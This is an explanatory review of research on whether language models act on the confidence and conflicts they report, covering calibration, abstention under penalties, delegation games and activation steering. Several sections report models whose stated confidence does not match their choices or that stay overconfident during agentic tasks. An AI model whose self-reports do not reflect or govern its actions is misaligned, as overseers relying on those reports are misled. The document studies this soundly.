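# Testing whether language models act on the uncertainty and contradictions they report, and checking those reports with human raters

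## What it means for a self-report to match behaviour

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can report a numerical confidence in an answer, a conflict between two of their instructions, or a rule they broke. Researchers compare these self-reports with what the model does next, because anyone who wants to rely on the reports needs to know whether they are related to its behaviour. Many of the concepts come from the psychology of metacognition, which studies how people judge their own knowledge and use those judgments.

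Suppose a model says it is 60% sure of its answer to a quiz question. It is then told that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses ten, and declining earns nothing. By its own figure the model should decline, since answering would earn 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points on average. If it answers anyway, its behaviour doesn't match its report. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test on penalties of this kind in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, and they concede that the confidence a model states may differ from any confidence in its internal computation. The 60% could therefore be a stock phrase that doesn't reflect any internal confidence, or it may be accurate but play no part in the decision.

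### Terms

A *self-report* is a statement that a model makes about its own knowledge, confidence, conflict or conduct, such as "I am 60% sure". A statement about the world, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", is not a self-report. The *downstream choice* is the act that researchers compare with the self-report. In the quiz case, that act is submitting the answer.

*Abstention* means declining to answer when the model could have answered. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for abstaining. One of the four answers was always right, so a model that output "5" was abstaining.

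An *acknowledgment* is a statement by the model that instructions, sources or its own claims contradict each other. For example, a model told to write fewer than 50 words and also to fill a page might say, "these two length limits conflict." An acknowledgment is *spontaneous* if the model volunteers it and *elicited* if somebody asked for it. Researchers count the two separately.

Confidence comes in two forms. *Verbal confidence* is the probability or grade of certainty that a model states when asked. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer and had it pick one of ten grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *Log-probability confidence* comes from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which the experimenter can read without asking the model how certain it is. If the token "2" has probability 0.7 where the answer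 is due, the model's log-probability confidence in option 2 is 0.7, whatever grade it would pick if asked.

Saying and doing are usually easy to tell apart in people, but a language model does both by producing text, so whether an output counts as a report or a choice can depend on the researcher. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) had models write KEEP or WITHDRAW after each answer, and then BET or NO_BET on whether it was correct. Cacioli treats KEEP or WITHDRAW as a decision. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) treats the same word as a monitoring signal, which makes it a self-report, and finds that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 both withdrew its answer and bet on it in 32.6% of items. This could be a report that conflicts with an act, or two conflicting reports. The second reading seems safer because neither word affected the task score in Cacioli's battery.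 Self-reports are better compared with choices that have consequences within the task.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that states a confidence of 0.9 across a set of answers, 90% of which should then be right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. It is calculated by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size.

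A model can have a calibration error of zero even if its confidence doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Such a model lacks discrimination, for which the standard measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones.

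Here is that model, A, beside an invented model B that has the same accuracy.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.6 on all 100 answers | 0.9 on 50 answers, 0.3 on the other 50 |
| Right answers | 60 | 45 of the 50 at 0.9, 15 of the 50 at 0.3 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| If it abstains below 0.5 | 100 answers, 40 of them wrong | 50 answers, 5 of them wrong |

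Model B's AUROC is calculated by pairing each right answer with each wrong one. Sixty right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. The last row of the table is the one that matters for behaviour. No abstention rule can improve on model A's error rate, because its confidence never varies, while model B can cut its errors from 40 to 5 by abstaining, though it also loses 15 right answers. AUROC, in turn, doesn't detect miscalibration. If every confidence that model B states were halved, its AUROC would stay at 0.81, but it would be badly underconfident.

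A similar gap appears in real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbal confidence with an internal signal and with a behavioural signal based on consensus among answers. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043 respectively, too close to rank. These figures were pooled over different sets of questions for each signal, so the comparison is rough. But the behavioural signal had more than double the resolution of verbal confidence. Resolution is the component of a probability score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones.

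In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, many of them on older models such as GPT-4, discrimination (AUROC) on factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that errs on a quarter of its answers. To bring its errors down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still lost about 28%, and the loss became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. Some newer models do better on some tasks. In a small medical pilot, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5, against 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Another model in that pilot made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. As models improve, experimenters need harder questions to produce the errors that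 AUROC requires.

### Monitoring and control

Discrimination makes a sensible choice possible but does not guarantee one, and psychologists have long distinguished the two abilities as *monitoring* and *control*. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. In monitoring, information flows up to the meta-level, and a person assesses their own performance. In control, information flows down, and the person uses that assessment to start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens call the two logically independent, and one of their diagrams shows a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but cannot control it.

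Psychologists measure monitoring and control separately because a final score mixes them. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly on the coming test, but they recalled 49%. The students may have misjudged how well they had learned the items, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have sensed that they were not ready and stopped anyway, which would be a failure of control. The score is consistent with both explanations, and only a rating taken when the students stopped studying could help to distinguish them.

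Other findings show that people's willingness to answer can change while the amount they recall correctly stays the same. Marijuana made people more likely to give a wrong answer instead of no answer, but it didn't change how much they recalled correctly or their threshold for claiming that they would recognise an answer. At high altitude on Mount Everest, people gave fewer wrong answers and recalled just as much correctly. Anyone who judged what these people knew only by how often they answered would have been wrong.

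Researchers mostly measure monitoring by asking people for judgments, and they measure control with other data, such as time spent studying. Nelson and Narens do not assume that the judgments are accurate. They compare their approach to that of an optician who studies a telescope's distortions, rather than an astronomer who trusts its image. On this view, a distorted self-assessment still matters because a person may act on it.

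Work on language models has adopted the scheme, but sometimes control moves to the harness, the software around the model, a change that is easy to miss. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the model is asked for self-assessments, and a learned rule in the harness uses them to determine how to proceed. The combined system may work very well without the model regulating anything.

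Cacioli measured control from the models' own responses, as the difference between how often a model withdraws wrong answers and how often it withdraws right ones. Of 20 models, eight had an average difference of at least 15 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39.4. Five others kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli describes these five as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would also keep all its answers. The results come from single runs by a single author, so the rankings are illustrative.

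### People's explanations of their own conduct

Doubt about self-reports is older than language models. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

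Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often judge what would plausibly have caused such a choice instead of consulting any memory of the process. The best evidence is that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment made guesses that closely resembled the participants' own reports. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish, and that the results do not show that people could never report accurately.

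Later work has found much more accurate reports in at least one kind of choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, and then say how much weight they had put on each feature. Across three studies, the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that best explained their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. People's reports were also more accurate than the estimates of observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy, which is hard to explain if self-reports are only plausible guesses.

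Nisbett and Wilson reason that if people knew position was swaying them, they would try to overcome it, so the persistence of the effect is a sign that they did not know. This assumes that monitoring brings control. That assumption needs testing in language models, as the quiz model that reports 60% and answers anyway illustrates.

### Reporting a problem and acting on it

A model may or may not report a problem, and it may or may not act on it, which gives four combinations. The problem can be an unreliable answer, as below, or two instructions that cannot both be followed. The experimenter has to know independently of the model's report that the problem exists, usually by having planted it.

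| | Acts on the problem | Does not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports it** | States 60% and declines | States 60% and answers |
| **Does not report it** | Declines without comment | Answers without comment |

Reporting the problem and acting on it is the desired behaviour, but it could also come from habit. A model whose training made it hedge and refuse whenever a question mentions medicine would often do both without assessing any particular answer.

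When a model reports a problem and carries on, it may have detected the problem but failed to adjust its behaviour. The report may also have been empty, a phrase that training made likely in such contexts. Carrying on is sometimes correct, too. If errors carry no penalty, a model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it. Unless the experimenter defines in advance what counts as acting on the problem, reasonable behaviour will be counted as a mismatch.

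When a model acts on something it does not report, it may be regulating its behaviour in a way it cannot or does not put into words, or the response format may equally have prevented a report. Kumaran and colleagues prompted models for a single number with "no spaces, no punctuation, no words", and for three of their four models the software cut the output off after three tokens. A model that abstained therefore could not explain why. The same is true of a model that must fill in a form or return only code. Silence can be counted as a failure to notice only if the format allows a comment.

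Cases where the model neither reports a problem nor acts on it are the hardest to interpret. The model may have missed the problem, or its internal activations may have registered it without affecting the output, and the text looks the same either way. A follow-up question can help, but it may also draw the model's attention to a problem it had missed.

### Truth, prediction and cause

"Does the self-report match the behaviour?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

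One question is whether the report is true. For a statement of confidence, this can mean that about 60% of the answers the model gives with 60% confidence are right. It can also mean that the report fits the model's own state. Yona and colleagues propose a test for this second sense, in which "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A model that says it is confident and repeats the same mistake every time passes their test, but its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. A true report also doesn't show that the model has access to its own workings. As *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* stresses for human introspection, an accurate account of a mental process may come from inference about it.

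Whether a self-report predicts a model's behaviour is a separate question from whether the report is accurate. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, verbal confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict when each model would abstain, beyond what the log-probabilities predicted.

Even when a report predicts an act, what it expresses may not help to cause the act. For example, an obscure name in a question might both lower the model's stated confidence and push it towards abstaining, so the two would go together even if confidence had no effect on abstention. Testing for a cause means changing the model's internal confidence and seeing whether abstention changes too. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the stated confidence itself cannot have caused the abstention, because it was collected in a separate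 pass and was not included in the prompt that offered abstention. If confidence did cause it, it did so through an internal state that affected both the stated confidence and the choice to abstain.

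## Do models abstain when errors become costly?

If errors carry a penalty, a model's reported confidence can be used to predict whether it should answer. The quiz model that is 60% sure should decline when a mistake loses ten points but answer when it loses one, so an experimenter can keep the question fixed, raise the penalty and see whether the choice changes. Wang and colleagues did this with ten models and found that abstention hardly changed, even at a penalty of 100 points. Later experiments suggest that the wording of the prompt partly explains this result.

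### When answering pays

Let c be the model's stated confidence and L the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. On average, answering is then worth

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−L) = c(1 + L) − L

The expected score from answering is zero or more when c ≥ L / (1 + L), so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence reaches that threshold. The threshold is 0.09 for a penalty of 0.1, 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.909 for 10 and 0.990 for 100.

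Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 and the penalty L is 10. Its confidence is below the threshold of 0.909, so answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points, while abstaining scores 0. If the model answers anyway, its *regret* is 1.2, the expected score of the best choice minus that of the choice it made. Because regret grows with the penalty, Wang and colleagues divide it by 1 + L. The *normalised regret* is 1.2 / 11 = 0.109, which is also the distance between 0.8 and 0.909. A model can also have regret from being too cautious. If it states 0.95 and abstains, it gives up an expected 0.45 points, or 0.041 after normalisation.

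*Policy consistency* is the share of questions on which the model's choice agrees with the rule. Like regret, it is calculated as if the model's stated confidence were accurate.

A model's *normalised utility* is the number of points it actually earns divided by 1 + L. On this scale, a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same scale as a scoring rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and abstaining earns nothing. The paper cautions that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

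### Ten models and three sets of questions

In Wang and colleagues' test, RiskEval, the prompt describes the model as a careful expert test-taker, gives the scoring rule, and asks for a best answer and a numerical confidence. The scoring rule includes a score of 0 for "ABSTAIN". The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100, while the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The researchers used all of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 128 questions each from Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions written by specialists, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems.

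Neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much as the penalty rose. Confidence should stay steady, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but the models should have abstained more often. Policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5, where the rule usually favoured answering and the models answered. It dropped sharply on the two harder sets at penalties of 10 or more.

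The table below shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last column gives the score each model would have received if software had withheld every answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Normalised utility, model's own choices | Normalised utility, outside rule |
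|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.181 | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
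| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.875 | 0.373 | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Regret measures the mismatch between the confidence a model reports and what it does, so an overconfident model can have low regret and still make bad decisions. Qwen3-Next-Thinking has the lowest regret in this table, but it scored worse than GPT-5-nano, which has the highest. Qwen3-Next-Thinking stated an average confidence of 0.935 for answers that were mostly wrong, so by its own figures, giving them was only a slight mistake.

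Wang and colleagues also tested a second prompt, which added "Use your confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN" and advised models to abstain and avoid the penalty if they weren't confident enough to answer. Abstention, regret and policy consistency stayed almost the same, so the lack of such an instruction doesn't explain the result.

All ten models date from 2025, and several are the smaller models in their families, so the figures may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

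### What the outside rule shows

The outside rule raised GPT-5-nano's normalised utility from −0.688 to −0.004, the largest gain in the table. The model's stated confidence averaged 0.506, far below the thresholds of 0.909 and above, so the rule must have withheld nearly all its answers. A model that always abstains scores exactly 0, so the rule would have produced a slightly higher score if GPT-5-nano had simply stated 0.5 on every question. The gain therefore does not show that the model's confidence contained the information needed to decide well, or that the model failed to use it.

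Every score in the last column is negative, so all ten models would have scored higher by abstaining on every one of these questions than by following the outside rule. On GPQA Diamond, at the same penalties, the rule brought three models above 0, but the best score was only 0.007. On GSM8K, the rule lowered GPT-5-nano's utility at high penalties from 0.005 to 0.002. The model's answers were mostly right, but it stated an average confidence of about 0.81, and the rule withheld some correct answers.

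These scores don't show that the confidence was useless either. An overconfident model may rank its answers well and still put too many wrong ones above the threshold. A better test is to withhold as many answers as the model did, starting with those it gave the lowest confidence, and check whether this removes more wrong answers than the model's own abstentions did.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Their prompt asked models to state their confidence, urged them to be truthful and humble, and told them they would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 0.7. Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers made it give its best guess, which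 showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. When the researchers ranked its answers by stated confidence and withheld the same number, they withheld 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. The model's stated confidence was therefore informative, and its own choices about when to abstain were almost as good as the ranking. The ranking's slight advantage was specific to this model. Averaged over three models, choices made under the I-CALM prompt separated wrong answers from right ones better than the confidence ranking did.

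### How the prompt offers abstention

GPT-5-mini was also one of the RiskEval models that kept answering at high penalties. Under the I-CALM prompt, it declined 44% of the questions. When Zong and colleagues only told it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it declined 71%, withholding more than half of its right answers. The two studies used different questions, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that the model is inherently unable to abstain.

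This matters for interpreting RiskEval because near-zero abstention hides any link between confidence and choice. If a model answers 99 questions out of 100, its choices barely vary, so confidence has almost nothing to predict. The model might be strongly biased towards answering and still be slightly more likely to abstain when unsure, but the test would miss this. The RiskEval prompt asks for a "best answer", which may add to the bias.

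*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the score given for it. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated threshold, and gave abstentions a score equal to that threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%.

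The threshold had almost no effect. With the extra line, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. The models with the extra line already abstained so often that their rates had little room to rise, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rates of four other models, which were between 38% and 66%, rose by at most 3.4 points. A high abstention rate is therefore no better evidence that a model follows the rule than a low one. In both cases, the experimenter has to change the threshold and see whether the rate changes with it.

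The models may have lacked a usable confidence to compare with the threshold. To check this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The average rose to 0.182 when Moon left out the question and answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31 with their own answers present, though on only 20 items. Yet on ordinary questions, their abstention rose by only about 3 points with the threshold. Some models seem to be able to partly apply a threshold to a probability they are given, but don't when they have to judge their own answers.

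There is evidence that larger models are more sensitive to stated thresholds. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues used instructed thresholds and steered internal activations, and they also found large models that abstained more as the threshold rose.

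### Whether points count as stakes

A model gains nothing from scoring well, so points in a prompt may not matter to it as money or marks do to a person. The ordinary RiskEval prompt also has no instruction to maximise the score. A model that ignores the penalty may therefore be able to act on its confidence but have no reason to treat the points as a goal. The second RiskEval prompt included an instruction to avoid the penalty, and models still answered. This weakens the objection, but that prompt had no instruction to maximise the score either.

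The prompt in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) explicitly tells the model to score as high as possible and lets it either answer or refuse by outputting the letter N. The paper also tests whether models refuse too often. When a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, answering has a higher expected score than refusing if the model's confidence is above 0.11. Random guessing among four options gives a 0.25 chance of being right, so a model should never refuse under this scoring.

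Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, went further and gave choices consequences within the experiment. Each model played a software contractor who was offered nine programming contracts in turn. A successful job paid $1, a failed one cost $1, and the researchers told the model to maximise profit. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model stated its probability of success. If it accepted, it wrote the code and then learned whether the code had passed and how much it had earned so far. The researchers ran 512 such sequences and selected the contracts so that the model could complete half of them overall, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

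All the models were overconfident and stayed so after repeated failures, but some still made better choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated probabilities only a little but cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 did not change its confidence or its acceptances much and continued to earn about nothing. The models whose profits rose gained mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete.

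Barkan and colleagues then asked whether each model's decisions were rational given its own stated probabilities. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the probability threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds correctly classified nearly all the decisions. They conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational and that the models did badly because their probability estimates were too high. Wang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that models report useful uncertainty but fail to act on it.

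The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A $1 reward and a $1 loss correspond to L = 1, and RiskEval also found high policy consistency at low penalties. Barkan and colleagues never raised the loss, so their experiment cannot show whether a larger one would have changed the models' choices. They also fitted the threshold to the decisions, whereas Wang and colleagues derived it from the points. Barkan and colleagues found that the models were risk-averse and declined some contracts whose stated odds were favourable. Those refusals would be inconsistent under RiskEval's rule, but Barkan and colleagues count them as rational for a cautious agent.

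The agreement between probabilities and decisions in the contract experiment is also weaker evidence of self-regulation than it looks. The model had to write its probability and then its decision on the same line, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the number. Where a model accepted nearly every contract, a very low probability threshold would classify nearly every decision correctly, whether or not confidence affected those decisions. For most models, the contracts came from programming tasks that either all or none of the models in the original group had solved. A general estimate of task difficulty would have been enough to separate the two kinds of task, without any information about the model's own abilities.

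Barkan and colleagues also tracked confidence during longer tasks, in which ten models could make up to 70 tool calls to fix a fault in a software repository. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked. An agent that used such estimates to decide when to stop would become less likely to stop the longer it continued.

### Deciding before answering

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, which was given to 20 models, has 524 items in six tasks. In five of the tasks, models answered and then responded KEEP or WITHDRAW, which did not affect the score. In the sixth, they chose beforehand whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline, and the choice affected their score. A direct answer earned full credit if right and none if wrong. A right answer after a hint earned half credit, and declining earned a quarter. Declining therefore has a higher expected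 score than answering directly only when the model has less than a 25% chance of being right, and asking for a hint can never be better than answering directly when that chance is above 50%.

Cacioli compared retrospective monitoring, measured by how much more often a model withdrew wrong answers than right ones, with prospective regulation, measured by how often it answered directly. Across the 20 models the correlation was r = .17, with a 95% confidence interval from −.29 to .57, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. Cacioli acknowledges that the correlation doesn't establish that the two abilities are independent, and relies more on individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was the most selective at withdrawing wrong answers but answered 98.6% of the sixth task's items directly, which Cacioli describes as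 monitoring without regulating.

The payoffs suggest another explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average of 0.91 on this task, so it must have been right on about nine items in ten, and at that accuracy answering directly is usually the best choice. The measure of regulation is also only a rate, so it doesn't show whether a model asked for hints on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for a hint on 13.9% of items, which is good regulation if those were the hard ones but otherwise lost credit needlessly. Even a precise correlation would only compare how well a model chooses which answers to withdraw with how often it answers directly.

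### Leaving the report out

So far, we have treated a model's stated confidence as its estimate of being correct, but it may be a poor measure of that estimate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models grade the chance that an earlier answer was correct, then separately choose whether to commit to it or abstain. If the grade mainly reflects commitment to the answer, as the title suggests, we will misjudge some of a model's choices by treating the grade as its best estimate of being right.

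Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided the problem by not asking for confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on 50 earlier questions. It must then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. Ackerman had already asked the model the same questions without a teammate, so he could check whether it kept those it had answered correctly and delegated the rest.

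Many models were slightly more likely to answer questions they had earlier answered correctly. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. Some models, particularly OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a much better teammate. Others followed misleading cues, for example by delegating questions with numerical answers even though they did better than average on those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

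These weak results partly reflect the measure. A model may act on its uncertainty and still do badly if that uncertainty is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman therefore used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers. The correlation between entropy and delegation reached almost 0.5 in the best model. In most cases entropy was more closely related to delegation than to the models' stated confidence, which followed the visible signs of difficulty more closely.

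Ackerman also tried a version with points, in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and the model could pass. The results were broadly similar, but choices depended more on how hard the question looked than they did in the teammate version. Penalty tests in general should therefore be interpreted with caution, because a model can decline questions that look hard without assessing its own answers.

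In a second game, Ackerman told models that an earlier answer was wrong, without showing them the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model must work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because models often change their answers anyway, he compared the results with those from a neutral prompt that told models the answer had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best showed only about half the increase that perfect self-prediction would give. Models that did well in this game did not always do well at delegating.

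In the Delegate Game, possible answers compete with the delegation symbol for the model's next token, so a highly probable answer could prevent delegation without the model assessing its confidence. To address this, Ackerman had selected models first output only a decision to answer or delegate, then showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The link between entropy and delegation weakened but generally remained.

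## Do the report and the decision share a cause?

When a model's stated confidence agrees with its choice, an internal state may have affected both. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the model may instead have matched its decision to the confidence score it had just written. Researchers can rule this out by measuring confidence in a separate pass, before any prompt mentions abstention. They can then test for a shared cause by altering the model's internal activations and seeing whether its choices change. Kumaran and colleagues did both in a four-phase experiment.

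### Confidence first, abstention later

In phase 1, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options included Michael Sugeno (the right answer) and Golden Gate. The researchers used log-probabilities to measure confidence in each answer and collected verbal confidence separately. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers used another 1,000 questions to find how much to flatten them to bring confidence closest to accuracy.

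Confidence has to be measured before the model is offered the option to abstain. Once the model can output "5" to abstain, that option takes some of the probability that would have gone to the answers. A low probability for the best answer may then result from the decision to abstain rather than cause it. The researchers saw signs of this in phase 4, where confidence measured with the option present predicted abstention almost regardless of the threshold they had set.

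Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from phase 1 confidence. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it has the form

P(abstain) = σ((T − c) / τ)

Here c is confidence, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. T is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ is how gradually abstention changes around that point. For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.20. With these values, the curve predicts that GPT-4o would abstain on 73% of questions where its confidence was 0.57 and on 27% where it was 0.97, so abstention becomes less likely as confidence rises, but there is no sharp cutoff.

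Some property of the questions might have explained the link between confidence and abstention, so the researchers added other predictors to the statistical model. These included how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, how well Wikipedia text matched the question, and ten numerical summaries of its wording. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of these. However, the control for wording was incomplete, since the ten summaries captured only 23% of the variation in the representation they came from. GPT-4o's choices about when to abstain were also not very selective. It abstained on more than half the questions, but this raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

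The phase 2 prompt encouraged caution. It told models to "be very careful" and that "it's better to be safe than sorry". It also warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. Because of this warning, "5" could partly mean "none of these is clearly correct", which a model could judge by comparing the options without assessing its own reliability. The 77% threshold therefore describes GPT-4o under this prompt and may not hold under others.

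Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The other four models abstained on 27% to 82% of questions in phase 2, so the result covers only models that abstain fairly often when a prompt urges them to. Llama behaved more like the models in RiskEval, the penalty test by Wang and colleagues.

### Steering the activations

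In phase 3, the researchers tested for a shared cause with *activation steering*. As a language model processes a prompt, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to the values in that list. In steering, an experimenter also adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, at a chosen layer and observes how the output changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

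They built the vector from questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstention option present. For each question, they calculated a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They picked 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones, averaged each group's activations at the last prompt token, and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one. Adding this vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident.

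Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These figures are averages over steering at each of layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it abstained most and 53.7% when it abstained least, so the additional answers were somewhat less accurate.

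The experiment shows that these activations affect abstention. It is less clear that they represent confidence, because the margin used to build the vector includes the probability of abstaining. That probability averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group. Some of the steering effect could therefore come from directly raising or lowering the probability of the token "5", without changing how Gemma evaluates its answers.

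Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect came through each of two routes. One was a shift in confidence, measured as the rise in the best answer's probability minus the rise in the probability of abstaining. The other was a change in policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to confidence and 26.2% to policy, and conclude that steering mostly did not change the policy.

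The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it appears. Gemma always output its most probable token, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than the best answer. This analysis measures confidence as the change in the gap between those two probabilities, so the measure would account for much of the effect whatever the steering vector represented. The measure also comes from probabilities recorded with the abstention option present, which the researchers themselves treat as a result of the decision in phase 4.

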